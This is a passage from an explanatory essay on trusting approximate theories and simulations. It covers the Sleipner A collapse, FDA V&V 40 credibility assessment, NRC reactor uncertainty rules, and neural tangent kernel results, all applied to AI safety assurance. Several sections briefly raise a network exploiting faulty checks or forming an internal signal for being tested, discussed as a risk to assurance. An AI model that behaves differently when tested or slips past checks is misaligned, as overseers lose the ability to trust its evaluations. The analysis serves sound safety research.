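Sleipner A was to be a gas platform in the North Sea. On August 23, 1991, its builders were lowering the concrete base into a Norwegian fjord to prepare it for the deck when a wall gave way and the base sank. The total loss was about $700 million. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues explain in *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (2000) that the wall should have withstood the pressure of 70 metres of water, or 105 metres with a safety factor of 1.5, but it broke at about 65 metres.

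Two errors had combined. The designers had used finite-element analysis, in which a computer divides a structure into small pieces and solves approximate equations for each. According to an extract from a report by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, the analysis underestimated the shear by 47%. The real shear was therefore about 1.9 times the calculated figure, more than a safety factor of 1.5 could cover. The building code's formula also greatly overestimated this wall's shear strength, and predicted that it would last until 120 metres.

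The safe theorem did not apply, because neither of its main conditions held. The calculated forces didn't balance the water pressure, and concrete without steel loops tends to fail in shear suddenly, with little chance for the load to move elsewhere. A hand calculation could have exposed the first problem, since the shear at the two ends of a wall must add up to the whole load on it. But the software had checked thousands of locations and hundreds of load cases and had not marked the ends of this wall as critical, so the engineers had no particular reason to look there. The margins were also thin, because a base with much thicker walls would not float.

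Sleipner A also appeared to have a good record and independent checks behind it. Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, notes that it was the twelfth platform base of its type from the same company, and a fairly small one. But on the larger Gullfaks platforms the builders could control the water pressure inside the cells where this wall stood, while on Sleipner A they had left the tops of those cells open. The outside reviewers checked only the documents that the client, Statoil, selected. Wackers disputes the usual verdict of a fundamental error and argues that the engineers did good work by the standards of their trade, at a time when the industry was trying to cut costs. If Wackers is right, the case is more worrying, because competent people following approved procedures still missed the fault.

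Statoil needed a replacement quickly, and its engineers designed one by hand using pre-computer methods. Collins and colleagues observe that expensive, formal quality assurance had not found the errors, and recommend that designers always check computer results with simple hand calculations. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) calls for more teaching of basic structural mechanics and better coordination between preliminary design and computer analysis.

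### Conditions for relying on approximate theory

Engineers have good reason to rely on an approximate theory of a structure when six conditions hold. A trained network meets few of them by itself, though its developer can supply some.

- Engineers know the direction of the error. The safe theorem guarantees this for ductile frames. Nobody has an equivalent for most approximate derivations about networks, and the bell-curve estimate could be wrong either way. Searching a network for failures errs in the unsafe direction, like guessing how a beam will collapse, because the estimate leaves out every failure that nobody found.

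- The margin is larger than the theory's likely error. A developer can insist on an estimated failure rate far below the tolerable one, but has to know how far is enough. In the forbidden-token example, even a hundredfold margin would not have covered a wrong guess about the tail of the curve. To choose a margin sensibly, developers would need what engineers get from breaking beams, a large set of derived failure rates alongside measured ones.

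- The structure is ductile, so that one overloaded part doesn't bring down the rest, and people get some warning. Networks offer no such assurance, since a small change to a prompt can turn a safe answer into a harmful one. The system around the network can have something like ductility if the developer limits what the network may do, keeps its actions reversible and has other systems watch it. This works only as far as those safeguards don't fail on the same inputs.

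- Similar structures have a long record. Developers have trained a great many networks, but the most capable ones are always new, and often larger than anything before them. That puts them closer to the Tacoma Narrows Bridge than to an ordinary office block. Small networks are cheap to train and test in large numbers, so a record for them is within reach, but somebody would still have to show that it carries over to large ones.

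- Somebody independent checks the work. For its highest class of structures, EN 1990 recommends that a different organization check the calculations. AI developers could meet this condition now by giving outsiders the weights, the derivation and the freedom to choose what to examine, which the reviewers of Sleipner A did not have.

- The loads don't search for weak points. Wind and snow can be severe, but they don't become more likely to strike a joint because its designer made a mistake there. A network open to the public doesn't meet this condition, because some users look for exactly the prompts that make it fail, and training itself may favour behaviour that a faulty check lets through.

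## How regulators decide whether to accept a simulation

Regulators judging a new heart pump, or a reactor's safety in an accident it has never had, have no long record of success to draw on, unlike the writers of building codes. A full experiment may be impossible or too dangerous, so the applicant may offer a computer simulation instead. A simulation is a non-rigorous derivation in which a computer approximately solves equations that approximately describe the device. Regulators of medical devices and nuclear power have written procedures for deciding when a simulation is good enough.

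### V&V 40, worked through for a rib plate

In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for judging simulations of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on that standard in its 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. The guidance covers models based on physical laws or known mechanisms, but not purely statistical models, including machine learning. An applicant has to show that the model is accurate enough for one stated use, rather than accurate in general.

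*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* (Park and Lee, 2026) applied the whole procedure to a titanium plate for mending broken ribs. The simulation reproduced a standard bending test, in which two rollers press down on the plate while two others support it from below.

The applicant begins with the question of interest, which must be about the device, not the model. In a webinar on the guidance, FDA scientist Pathmanathan (2024) gave "Is the device safe?" as an example of a question that is too broad. Park and Lee asked whether plates with ten or twelve screw holes would do worse in the bending test than the existing eight-hole plate. That question is specific enough to answer, but the answer would not show how a longer plate behaves on a moving rib.

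The context of use is the role the model plays in answering the question, alongside any other evidence. For the longer plates, the simulation was to be the only evidence. Park and Lee also considered a second context, in which the simulation would supplement physical tests of plates already curved to fit the rib.

Model risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. Applicants usually determine it from a grid of these two factors. For the longer plates, the model's influence was high and the consequence of a wrong decision was medium, since a failed plate may mean another operation. For the curved plates, the model's influence was only medium.

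The risk then determines the credibility goals. V&V 40 lists 23 factors, such as the number of specimens tested, and suggests grades of rigour for each. For specimens, the grades run from one, to several, to enough for proper statistics. Park and Lee required the simulation to come within 5% of experiment for the longer plates and within 10% for the curved ones. But they also set low goals for the numbers of specimens and test conditions to match the evidence they had, instead of basing those goals on the risk. Pathmanathan recommends showing the plan to the FDA before doing the work, which makes it easier to notice when goals have been fitted to the evidence.

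Verification checks that the computer solves the equations correctly, and it needs no experiments. Park and Lee ran the software on a problem with a known exact answer and found an error of 0.7%. They also divided the plate into smaller and smaller pieces. Shrinking the pieces from 0.3 mm to 0.25 mm changed the highest stress by about 0.6% and did not change the force on the plate, so they kept the 0.3 mm pieces.

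For validation, which compares the model with the real world, Park and Lee bent five eight-hole plates and discarded one that had slipped. The simulation overestimated the plate's stiffness by 2.2% and the force at which it started to bend permanently (the yield force) by 2.8%. It underestimated the force needed to bend the plate by 10 mm by 4.7%. These errors are all below 5%, but Park and Lee had chosen the friction between plate and rollers partly because that value gave the best match to the same experiments. Other plausible values would have put the force at 10 mm between 9% too low and 12% too high. Pathmanathan's webinar defined validation as a test against data independent of those used to build the model, and the data for the force at 10 mm were not fully independent.

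Uncertainty quantification asks how large a disagreement the known uncertainties could explain. Park and Lee ran 30 simulations, varying the stiffness of the titanium and the spacing of the rollers within their likely ranges. They combined the resulting spread, $u_{\text{input}}$, with the experimental uncertainty, $u_D$, and the numerical error, $u_{\text{num}}$:

$$u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_{\text{input}}^2 + u_D^2}$$

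For the plate's stiffness, in newtons per millimetre, $u_{\text{input}}$ was 1.04 and $u_D$ was 0.19. Park and Lee had not estimated $u_{\text{num}}$ and set it to zero, so $u_{\text{val}}$ was 1.06. They multiplied this by 1.73, for what they treat as 95% confidence, and got 1.83. The simulation was off by about 1.3, which is small enough for the uncertainties to explain. For the force at 10 mm, the error was more than twice what the uncertainties could explain. Park and Lee attributed that error to their simplified description of how titanium hardens after it starts to yield.

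This test is easier to pass when the experiment is imprecise, so it needs to be used together with the 5% limit. The result also depends on how experimental uncertainty is assigned. The plate's bending strength is the yield force multiplied by 8 mm, so the two should pass or fail together. In Park and Lee's results, the yield force passes and the bending strength fails because they gave the bending strength a proportionally smaller experimental uncertainty.

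The last step is to assess applicability, which is how close the validation tests are to the actual use. According to *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021), confidence is higher when the conditions of use are near the tested ones. The simulation predicted that extra holes would change the plate's performance by less than 0.2%. This is plausible, because the rollers press on the same short stretch of plate however long the plate is. But nobody had bent a ten-hole or twelve-hole plate. Park and Lee had intended the simulation to be used on its own, but they conclude that somebody would have to do that test first.

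They did have experiments for the curved plates, and the errors were within the 10% limit. The simulation overestimated the yield force by about 3% for the flat plate, and by about 6% and 7% for the two ways of mounting the curved one. Park and Lee's limits ignore the direction of an error, which a structural engineer would want to know, since a plate that is weaker than predicted is more dangerous than one that is stronger.

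### A pump model that passed only part of the way

An assessor can also accept a model for some conditions and reject it for others. *Establishing the Credibility of Computational Models of Blood Pumps* (Goodin and Taskin, 2026) describes an exercise that treated an FDA benchmark pump as a heart-support implant and asked whether it would destroy too many red blood cells. The assessors compared the simulation with experiments at three combinations of flow and speed, and relied on the simulation alone at two more extreme ones. Using hypothetical figures for blood damage, the assessors judged the prediction credible at one of the two untested conditions but not at the other, so the manufacturer would need further evidence, such as animal tests.

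Simulations of this kind often estimate blood damage from the shear stress on the blood, $\tau$, and the time it lasts, $t$:

$$D = A\,\tau^{\beta}\,t^{\alpha}$$

Modellers get the constants $A$, $\beta$ and $\alpha$ by fitting the formula to experiments, and they usually have to adjust them to match laboratory results. Dirkes (2026) compared absolute predictions with measurements on the benchmark pump and a benchmark nozzle. Stress-based formulas of this form were wrong by several orders of magnitude, while a model of how cell membranes stretch and leak through pores agreed with the measurements to within their scatter. A fitted formula can therefore look accurate on the device that supplied its data and fail badly on another, even when the flow simulation is good.

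### From pessimistic calculations to best estimates

If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the fuel loses its coolant but keeps producing heat. An emergency system must keep the metal tubes around the fuel, called cladding, below 2,200°F. Since 1974 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a prescribed set of deliberately pessimistic assumptions, known as Appendix K, for calculating the cladding temperature. If the calculated temperature stays below the limit under these assumptions, the true temperature should too.

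By the 1980s experiments had shown that real temperatures would be much lower than the calculated ones. According to the NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), the old rules restricted how some plants could operate and drew engineers' and regulators' attention away from real safety problems towards assumptions known to be unphysical. The NRC also warned, in the final rule that changed the policy (Federal Register, 1988), that inaccurate calculations could lead to worse cooling systems and operating procedures.

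Since 1988, an operator has been allowed to submit a best estimate with its uncertainty instead. The model should predict the average of the experimental results, and the operator must show that the temperature stays under the limit with high probability, which the NRC takes to mean 95%. The agency chose that figure mainly because engineers already used it in similar work. It didn't ask for proof because, according to its guide, "a completely rigorous mathematical treatment is neither practical nor required" for a calculation this complex. But the applicant has to state the approximations carefully enough for the staff to judge them.

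The NRC's researchers developed Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU), a procedure for evaluating accident simulations ("code" here means the simulation program). Analysts choose an accident, rank the physical processes that matter most in it, check that the program represents those processes, and measure its errors against experiments. They then combine these errors with the uncertainty about the state of the plant. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.203, announced in the Federal Register (2006), later set out a general process for developing and assessing accident models.

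Scale is the hardest part. The test facilities are much smaller than a reactor, and most use electrically heated rods instead of nuclear fuel. The NRC therefore wants comparisons with facilities of several sizes. It will not accept a program that cannot handle the change of scale if the program's predictions err on the unsafe side.

Operators could use the new method to justify running reactors at higher power, trading some of the old safety margin for more electricity. One commissioner asked whether the rule should forbid such increases until the agency had resolved its outstanding safety questions. The agency declined to forbid them, having calculated that a 5% increase in power would have a negligible effect on risk. It also let operators keep using the old method, which was still in force in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*.

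When someone finds errors in an approved model, the 1988 rule requires the operator to add up the absolute values of their effects on the calculated temperature and report promptly if the total exceeds 50°F. The NRC wanted to know about serious faults in a model even when their effects cancelled, so errors of +100°F and −100°F count as 200°F. The same requirement would suit other kinds of derivation.

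### The 59-run rule

Reactor analysts have to derive a 95% limit on the temperature from uncertain inputs. The 1989 guide allows them to assume a bell curve and take the average plus two standard deviations. The 95th percentile requires only 1.645 standard deviations, and the excess allows for doubt about the curve. Reactor vendors later adopted a method that needs no assumption about the curve's shape.

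An analyst draws every uncertain input at random from its likely range, runs the simulation, and repeats this $N$ times. Each run has a 95% chance of falling below the true 95th percentile of the simulation's results, whatever the shape of their distribution. The chance that all $N$ runs fall below it is $0.95^N$, so the chance that the hottest run lies above it is

$$1 - 0.95^N$$

The chance that at least one run lands in the hottest 5% of all possible runs is 94.9% for 58 runs and 95.15% for 59. So if the hottest of 59 runs reaches 2,050°F, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of all possible runs would stay below 2,050°F. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of uncertain inputs. This is the rule of three again, with simulated runs in place of tests, since 3/59 is about 5%.

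The analyst must also accept the first set of 59 runs. If the analyst runs two sets and reports the lower maximum temperature, the chance that it exceeds the 95th percentile is only 90.5%. If the analyst picks the lowest maximum from five sets, the chance is about 78%.

More importantly, the guarantee covers the simulation's results, not the reactor's actual temperature. Applying it to the reactor assumes that the program gives the right temperature for each set of inputs and that the real inputs vary as the analyst supposes. If the program were 200°F too low in every run, the 59 results would look just as reassuring, but the real maximum in the example would have been 2,250°F, which is over the limit. Like structural engineers, analysts try to account for this by treating the program's known errors as additional random inputs, but an effect that appeared in none of the experiments is still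 missing from all 59 runs.

### Margins and uncertainties in nuclear weapons

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992, but its weapons laboratories must still report every year on whether the ageing stockpile would work. They rely on simulations, on data from more than 1,000 earlier tests, and on experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

Their method, called quantification of margins and uncertainties, divides a weapon's operation into stages and identifies what each stage needs to succeed. For example, the first stage must release enough energy to set off the second. The margin, $M$, is the expected energy minus the minimum required, and $U$ is the uncertainty in that difference. The laboratories want the ratio $M/U$ to be well above one at every stage. This ratio resembles the structural engineer's reliability index, except that $U$ need not be a standard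 deviation.

That exception matters because the same ratio can correspond to very different failure rates. Suppose $M/U$ is 2 and the errors follow a bell curve. If $U$ is one standard deviation, the stage fails about one time in 44. If $U$ is two standard deviations, the margin is four standard deviations, and the stage fails about one time in 32,000. How the uncertainties are combined can matter as much. Suppose the margin is 15 units and there are three sources of uncertainty of 6 units each. Adding them gives a $U$ of 18 and a ratio of 0.83, which fails the test. Treating them as independent and taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a $U$ of 10.4 and a ratio of 1.44, which passes.

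The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, raised these concerns among others when it reviewed the method in *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties* (2009). Its committee considered the framework sound and valuable. But it found that the laboratories defined and calculated the terms differently, and it wanted them to document their methods and expert judgements better. An outsider can't interpret the ratio without knowing how the laboratory arrived at $U$.

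The laboratories have an advantage over most users of simulations because the weapons are close to designs that worked in real tests. Replaced parts and ageing gradually move the weapons away from those designs, and the simulations have to predict the effects of these changes.

### Whether a model of an open system can be validated at all

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) objects to calling such models "verified" or "validated". It argues that verifying something means establishing that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system such as mathematics, where all the premises are known. Groundwater, climate and other natural systems are open, so modellers never know all the inputs and have to fill the gaps with assumptions.

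On this view, agreement with observations can confirm a model to some degree but never show that it is true, because two different models can fit the same data and a model can be right by accident when its errors cancel. The objection mattered in practice because governments were using such models to judge whether buried nuclear waste would remain contained for thousands of years, and the word "validated" could persuade the public that the question was settled.

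Part of the reply is that engineers mean something more modest by "verification" and "validation". In V&V 40, verification covers only whether the computer solved the equations correctly, which is largely a mathematical question. Rykiel (1996) argued in *Testing Ecological Models* that validating a model means showing that it performs well enough for its intended purpose, not that it is true. For example, the assumption that a beam's cross-sections stay flat when it bends is false but adequate for most floors.

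Engineers can also look for errors that cancel, which is why the NRC asks analysts to check quantities other than the peak temperature. In the rib plate simulation, raising the friction from its lowest to its highest value increased the force at 10 mm by more than 20% but barely changed the stiffness. A wrong friction value could therefore offset another error in the force, but not much of one in the stiffness.

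These replies seem adequate when the simulation is used under conditions close to those tested. They are much weaker for a prediction about the next 10,000 years, because the tests then showed good performance on something other than what is being predicted. V&V 40 allows for this by making applicability a separate step. Even when the use is close to the tests, somebody has to decide how much disagreement between simulation and experiment is tolerable, and *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* says that this decision is often subjective.

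### Filling in the form for a theory of generalization

In January 2025, the FDA proposed a similar procedure for AI models that produce evidence about drugs, in its draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry*, the procedure has seven steps, and how much evidence it requires depends on the context of use and the model risk. The US health department still listed the guidance as a draft in July 2026.

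In the FDA's draft, the AI makes the predictions. A theory of how networks generalize would be closer to the rib plate simulation, because it uses equations to predict how a device behaves, and here the device is the network. Suppose a developer has trained a language model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, and wants to claim that it will also refuse requests involving techniques that nobody has invented yet. The developer can't test the model on those techniques, so it offers a theory that predicts the failure rate on them from the amount and variety of the training data.

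| V&V 40 step | What the developer could write | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Will the model refuse at least 999 in 1,000 requests for help with techniques invented in the year after its training? | Yes |
| Context of use | The theory is the only evidence about new techniques; tests cover the known ones | Yes |
| Model risk | High influence, high consequence | Yes |
| Credibility goals | Predicted failure rates within a factor of two of measured ones | In part |
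| Verification | The program that solves the theory's equations gives the right answer in cases with exact solutions, such as linear regression | Yes |
| Validation | Predicted and measured failure rates for several hundred small networks | In part |
| Uncertainty quantification | The spread across random starting weights and samples of training data | In part |
| Applicability | | No |

The credibility goals are incomplete because no standard links a level of risk to a required accuracy for theories of this kind. The developer would have to set the accuracy requirement itself, here a factor of two, and persuade a regulator to accept it, preferably before seeing the results.

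To validate the theory, the developer could train small networks only on techniques known before a certain date, use the theory to predict their failure rates on later techniques, and then measure those rates. This would be a fair test, and a theory that failed it would deserve no further attention. But small networks may not be able to understand the requests that matter, and training several hundred large ones would cost far too much.

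Cost also limits uncertainty quantification. Among 59 small networks that differ only in their random starting weights and data, the highest failure rate would exceed the 95th percentile for such networks with 95% confidence. But a developer usually trains the largest model only once. Even with many networks, the spread between them wouldn't show how wrong the theory is, just as 59 runs of a reactor program don't reveal an error they all share.

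Applicability involves a change of scale and a change of inputs. Reactor engineers test at several scales, and developers could similarly train networks of several sizes and check whether the theory's errors grow with size. But reactor engineers also know that energy and mass are conserved at every size, whereas a theory of networks may hold only in a limited regime, and the network at hand has to fall within it.

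The change of inputs is harder because nobody knows how to measure it. An assessor can describe the blood pump's operating conditions by flow and speed and see which ones lie beyond the tests. The assessor can likewise compare the rib plates by length and curvature. For requests to a language model, there is no agreed list of the properties that matter. Wording is an unreliable measure, because changing a few characters may reverse the answer, and rewording almost the whole request may leave it the same. The developer could measure how similar the network's internal activity is for old and new requests, but that measure of similarity would depend on the very network under assessment. The techniques in question also don't exist yet, so there is nothing to measure.

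When applicability is weak, V&V 40 allows the computational model to be given less influence on the decision. Park and Lee did this for the curved plates by also testing them physically. The AI developer can't test future techniques before release, but could give the AI model to a few vetted users first, watch how it handles new techniques as they appear, and keep the ability to withdraw it. The theory would then help to decide how many people get access at the start, and a wrong prediction would do less harm.

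## Checking that a theory describes the network at hand: the neural tangent kernel

The developer in that example could not complete the applicability step, partly because a theory of networks may hold only under certain conditions. The neural tangent kernel is the best-documented case of this problem. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), and the theory's central results are theorems about how very wide networks train. Later measurements showed that most practical networks train differently. In at least one comparison, a crude fit to data from a small network would have given better predictions than the theorem.

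### Deriving the kernel

A network's output $f(x;\theta)$ depends on its weights $\theta$ in a complicated way. But if training moves the weights only slightly from their starting values $\theta_0$, a straight-line approximation is accurate:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ gives the rate at which the output for input $x$ changes with each weight. The approximation is linear in the weights but can be a very complicated function of $x$.

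The neural tangent kernel compares two inputs by taking the inner product of their gradients:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')$$

If this number is large, a training step that raises the output for $x$ also raises it for $x'$. If it is zero, training on one input does not change the output for the other.

Suppose the loss is half the sum of the squared errors $e_i = f(x_i) - y_i$, where $y_i$ is the desired output, and the training steps are tiny. The weights then move at the rate $-\sum_j e_j \nabla f(x_j)$. Taking the inner product with $\nabla f(x_i)$ gives the rate at which each error changes:

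$$\frac{de_i}{dt} = -\sum_j K(x_i,x_j)\,e_j$$

This equation is exact for any network if $K$ is always computed from the current weights. The approximation is to keep $K$ at its starting value. The errors then split into patterns, the eigenvectors of $K$, and each decays independently as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue.

Take two training inputs with the kernel matrix

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

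Its eigenvectors are $(1,1)$, with eigenvalue 3, and $(1,-1)$, with eigenvalue 1. The sum of the two errors therefore decays as $e^{-3t}$ and their difference as $e^{-t}$. If the network starts with an error of 1 on one input and 0 on the other, the errors at $t=1$ are about 0.21 and −0.16. Reducing the first error temporarily creates an error on the second input, because the two inputs are similar under the kernel. Both errors eventually go to zero.

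The kernel also gives the trained network's answer on an input outside the training data. If all outputs start at zero, the final output is

$$f(x) = k(x)^{\top} K^{-1} y$$

where $k(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and each training input. For a new input with a kernel value of 1 to both training inputs above, the answer is $(y_1+y_2)/3$. An analyst who could trust the frozen kernel would know how a network was going to behave on untested inputs without training it, which is just what the developer worried about future cyberattacks wanted.

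### What the theorems prove

Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, one after another, the kernel at random initialization converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the type of nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. In this limit, the kernel also stays constant for any finite training time. Roughly speaking, this is because a very wide network has so many weights that a tiny change in each is enough to change the output.

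*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proved a version for finite networks trained to completion. If the layers are wide enough, the network's output on a given test input is almost certain to be within a chosen tolerance of the kernel formula's prediction. *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021) extended the frozen-kernel result to many other network designs.

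A frozen kernel brings two guarantees. If its smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ is above zero, every error pattern shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_{\min}t}$, so training can't get stuck, even if the error on a single input grows for a while. The error on fresh inputs also has an upper limit. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) cites a bound, due to Cao and Gu, that for a network of depth $L$ and $N$ training examples is proportional to

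$$L\sqrt{\frac{y^{\top}K^{-1}y}{N}}$$

In the two-input example, $y^{\top}K^{-1}y$ is 2/3 if both desired outputs are 1, and 2 if they are 1 and −1. The bound is about 1.7 times looser when similar inputs need opposite answers, which seems right. Some of the early guarantees held only if a factor multiplying the network's output shrank. Kim, Lozano and Yang (2020) aimed to fix this with a tighter analysis in *A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks*.

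### Lazy and rich training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that a frozen kernel depends more on scale than on width. They call training lazy when a network behaves like its linear approximation throughout, which happens when the output is already so sensitive to the weights that tiny changes to them are enough to fit the data.

A network with only two weights, $f = a \cdot b \cdot x$, can be lazy or not. Its gradient is $(bx, ax)$, so its kernel for an input $x$ with itself is $(a^2+b^2)x^2$. Suppose the weights start at $a=b=10$ and the target for their product is 101. Both weights end at about 10.05, and $a^2+b^2$ rises by 1%, from 200 to 202. The frozen kernel predicts how long the error takes to halve, with an error of about 0.3% or less in that time.

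Now suppose the weights start at $a=b=0.1$ and the target is 1. Both weights end at 1, and $a^2+b^2$ grows a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 2. With $x=1$, the frozen kernel predicts that the error will halve at $t \approx 35$, but it actually halves at $t \approx 2.3$.

Chizat and colleagues give a criterion that an analyst can calculate before training. For squared loss, training is lazy if

$$\kappa = \|f_0 - y\|\,\frac{\|\nabla^2 f\|}{\|\nabla f\|^2} \ll 1$$

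where $f_0$ is the starting output and $\nabla^2 f$ measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. For the two-weight network with $x=1$, $\kappa$ is $|ab-y|/(a^2+b^2)$, which is 0.005 from the large start and 49.5 from the small one. Multiplying a network's output by a large constant makes $\kappa$ small, provided the starting output is near zero, so a developer can make almost any network lazy, however narrow it is. With the usual random starting weights, growing width has the same effect.

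In rich training, by contrast, the network learns new internal features, which changes the kernel. A slightly larger example is the network $f = a(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$, which starts from $a=0.1$ and $b_1=b_2=0$ and is trained to output $x_1$. The starting kernel is $0.01(x_1x_1' + x_2x_2')$, which weights $x_1$ and $x_2$ equally. After training, $a$ and $b_1$ are both about 1, and the kernel is about $2x_1x_1' + x_2x_2'$. It now gives $x_1$ twice as much weight as $x_2$ when comparing inputs, because the target output depends only on $x_1$.

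A network can need much less data if it learns which parts of the input matter. Chizat and colleagues trained a 50-neuron network to imitate a three-neuron network, using 1,000 examples of 100 numbers each. Larger starting weights made training lazier, and the error on new examples rose.

### Kernel predictors against trained networks

The main comparisons between kernels and trained networks date from 2018 to 2022 and mostly used small images, so the results are now dated. Arora and colleagues calculated the exact kernel for infinitely wide convolutional networks, the standard type for images at the time, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They compared it with trained networks of the same design, leaving out techniques such as data augmentation that would have favoured the networks. The best kernel classified 77.4% of the test images correctly, and the best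 network 83.8%.

In the simpler of two designs, the network's accuracy rose from 60% with three layers to 76% with 21, while the kernel's stayed at about 65%. The kernel beat the shallow networks, although the three-layer network in this design did not fully fit its training data.

Chizat and colleagues found a much larger gap when they forced two networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, to train lazily by multiplying their outputs by ten million. The lazy versions reached test accuracies of 61.7% and 56.7%, against 89.7% and 91.0% for ordinary training. Much of that gap may arise because the lazy networks fit even their training data poorly, classifying only 61% and 55% of the training images correctly.

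Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a network is in the kernel regime, because a kernel and a network can score the same and still respond differently to more data. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) reported 89% accuracy on the same images with a related kind of fixed kernel, matching AlexNet, a trained network from 2012.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore measured how fast the error in telling dogs from horses falls as the training data grows. They trained the network and the kernels in the same way and kept the theorem's scaling of the weights, so that all of them would agree at infinite width. The error fell as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent of 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for the kernel calculated from the network's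 starting weights. At those rates, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network, 26 times for the infinite-width kernel and 42 times for the starting kernel.

An analyst who knew no theory could have measured the exponent on a network a quarter as wide and predicted 0.276. That is much closer to the actual value, 0.307, than the theorem's prediction of 0.213, even though nobody can prove that exponents carry over from one width to another.

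The theorem was correct. When Vyas and colleagues made the networks extremely wide, the networks' test performance got worse and approached the kernel's. But the equivalence requires layers with many more neurons than there are training examples, and in practice there are nearly always far more examples than neurons.

### How far kernels move in real training

Other experiments measured the kernel directly. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) calculated it for 25 random images before and after training. Apart from a rescaling of the whole kernel, the kernels of wide networks hardly changed, as the theorem predicts. In simple convolutional networks the kernel grew enormously, and more so in wider ones, which seems to contradict the theorem. But almost all of that change was the rescaling, which has the same effect as a different learning rate.

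In Wide ResNets, which performed much better in practice, the kernels instead changed more as the networks got wider. This depended on combining two common components: shortcut connections, which skip layers, and batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. When Goldblum and colleagues removed either one, the correlation between the kernels before and after training became nearly constant across widths. So an assessor can't assume that making a network wider brings it closer to the theory.

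Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured the change with a formula that ignores rescaling. For kernel matrices $K_0$ and $K_1$ on the same inputs, the distance is

$$S = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_0K_1)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_0^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(K_1^2)}}$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The distance is zero if one kernel is a multiple of the other. In a 20-layer ResNet, the kernel changed fast during the first two or three passes through the training data, then more slowly, but never stopped.

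To test whether these changes mattered, Fort and colleagues trained the network normally up to some point, froze the kernel there and finished training with the linear approximation. Freezing the kernel after three or four passes gave less than about a third of the error from freezing it at the start. *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021) reports that normal training was also faster than training with the frozen starting kernel. Scaling the starting kernel up to the final kernel's size did not close the gap, so normal training must have changed the kernel's shape in a useful way.

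### Limits in which networks learn features

Theorists responded by taking a different limit. Simon and colleagues explain that if the final layer's weights scale as one over the width, rather than one over its square root, the other weights have to move further to produce the same output, so an infinitely wide network learns features. Several groups worked this out for shallow networks in 2018 and 2019 and for deep ones in 2020 and 2021. Their work led to the Maximal Update Parameterization, a set of rules for adjusting the starting weights and learning rates as a network gets wider. The rules have helped developers tune these settings on a small model and carry them over to a large one.

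In December 2024, *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* still ranked kernel theory among the most successful tools for analysing networks, though its subtitle suggests that it aims to go beyond that theory. Simon and colleagues (2026) think the lazy limit is probably not the right one to study, because it excludes feature learning.

An assessor who reads that a result holds "for infinitely large networks" should therefore ask which limit the theorist took. This applies to depth too. Dividing each layer's contribution by the depth leads realistic transformers to different solutions than dividing it by the square root of the depth, and Simon and colleagues say it isn't yet clear which limit matters more.

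### Why the regime matters for safety

In the lazy limit, a network's internal response to any given input hardly changes during training. The infinite-width kernel doesn't depend on the training data, so it is the same whether the developer trains the network on poetry or on malware, and only the fitted outputs differ. But the abilities that worry safety researchers, such as finding flaws in software or telling a test from real use, presumably rest on features that a network learns from its data. A derivation that holds the kernel fixed assumes that no such features form, so it can't be evidence that a model will not form an internal signal for being under test.

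Lazy networks can still be harmful, since a fixed kernel can fit almost any behaviour given enough data. But the kernel usually needs more data than a real network does, so estimates based on it tend to overstate how much data the real network needs. Simon and colleagues call these estimates overly pessimistic, which is true for someone who wants the model to learn, but they are too optimistic for someone who hopes it won't learn a dangerous skill.

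Suppose a developer argues that a model will acquire such a skill only if its error on the relevant task falls tenfold. With the infinite-width exponent that Vyas and colleagues measured, this would take about 50,000 times as much data, which might sound reassuring. With the real network's exponent, it would take about 1,800 times as much. Nobody has shown that either trend continues that far, but the kernel clearly errs on the unsafe side by overestimating the data needed.

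### What the kernel is still good for

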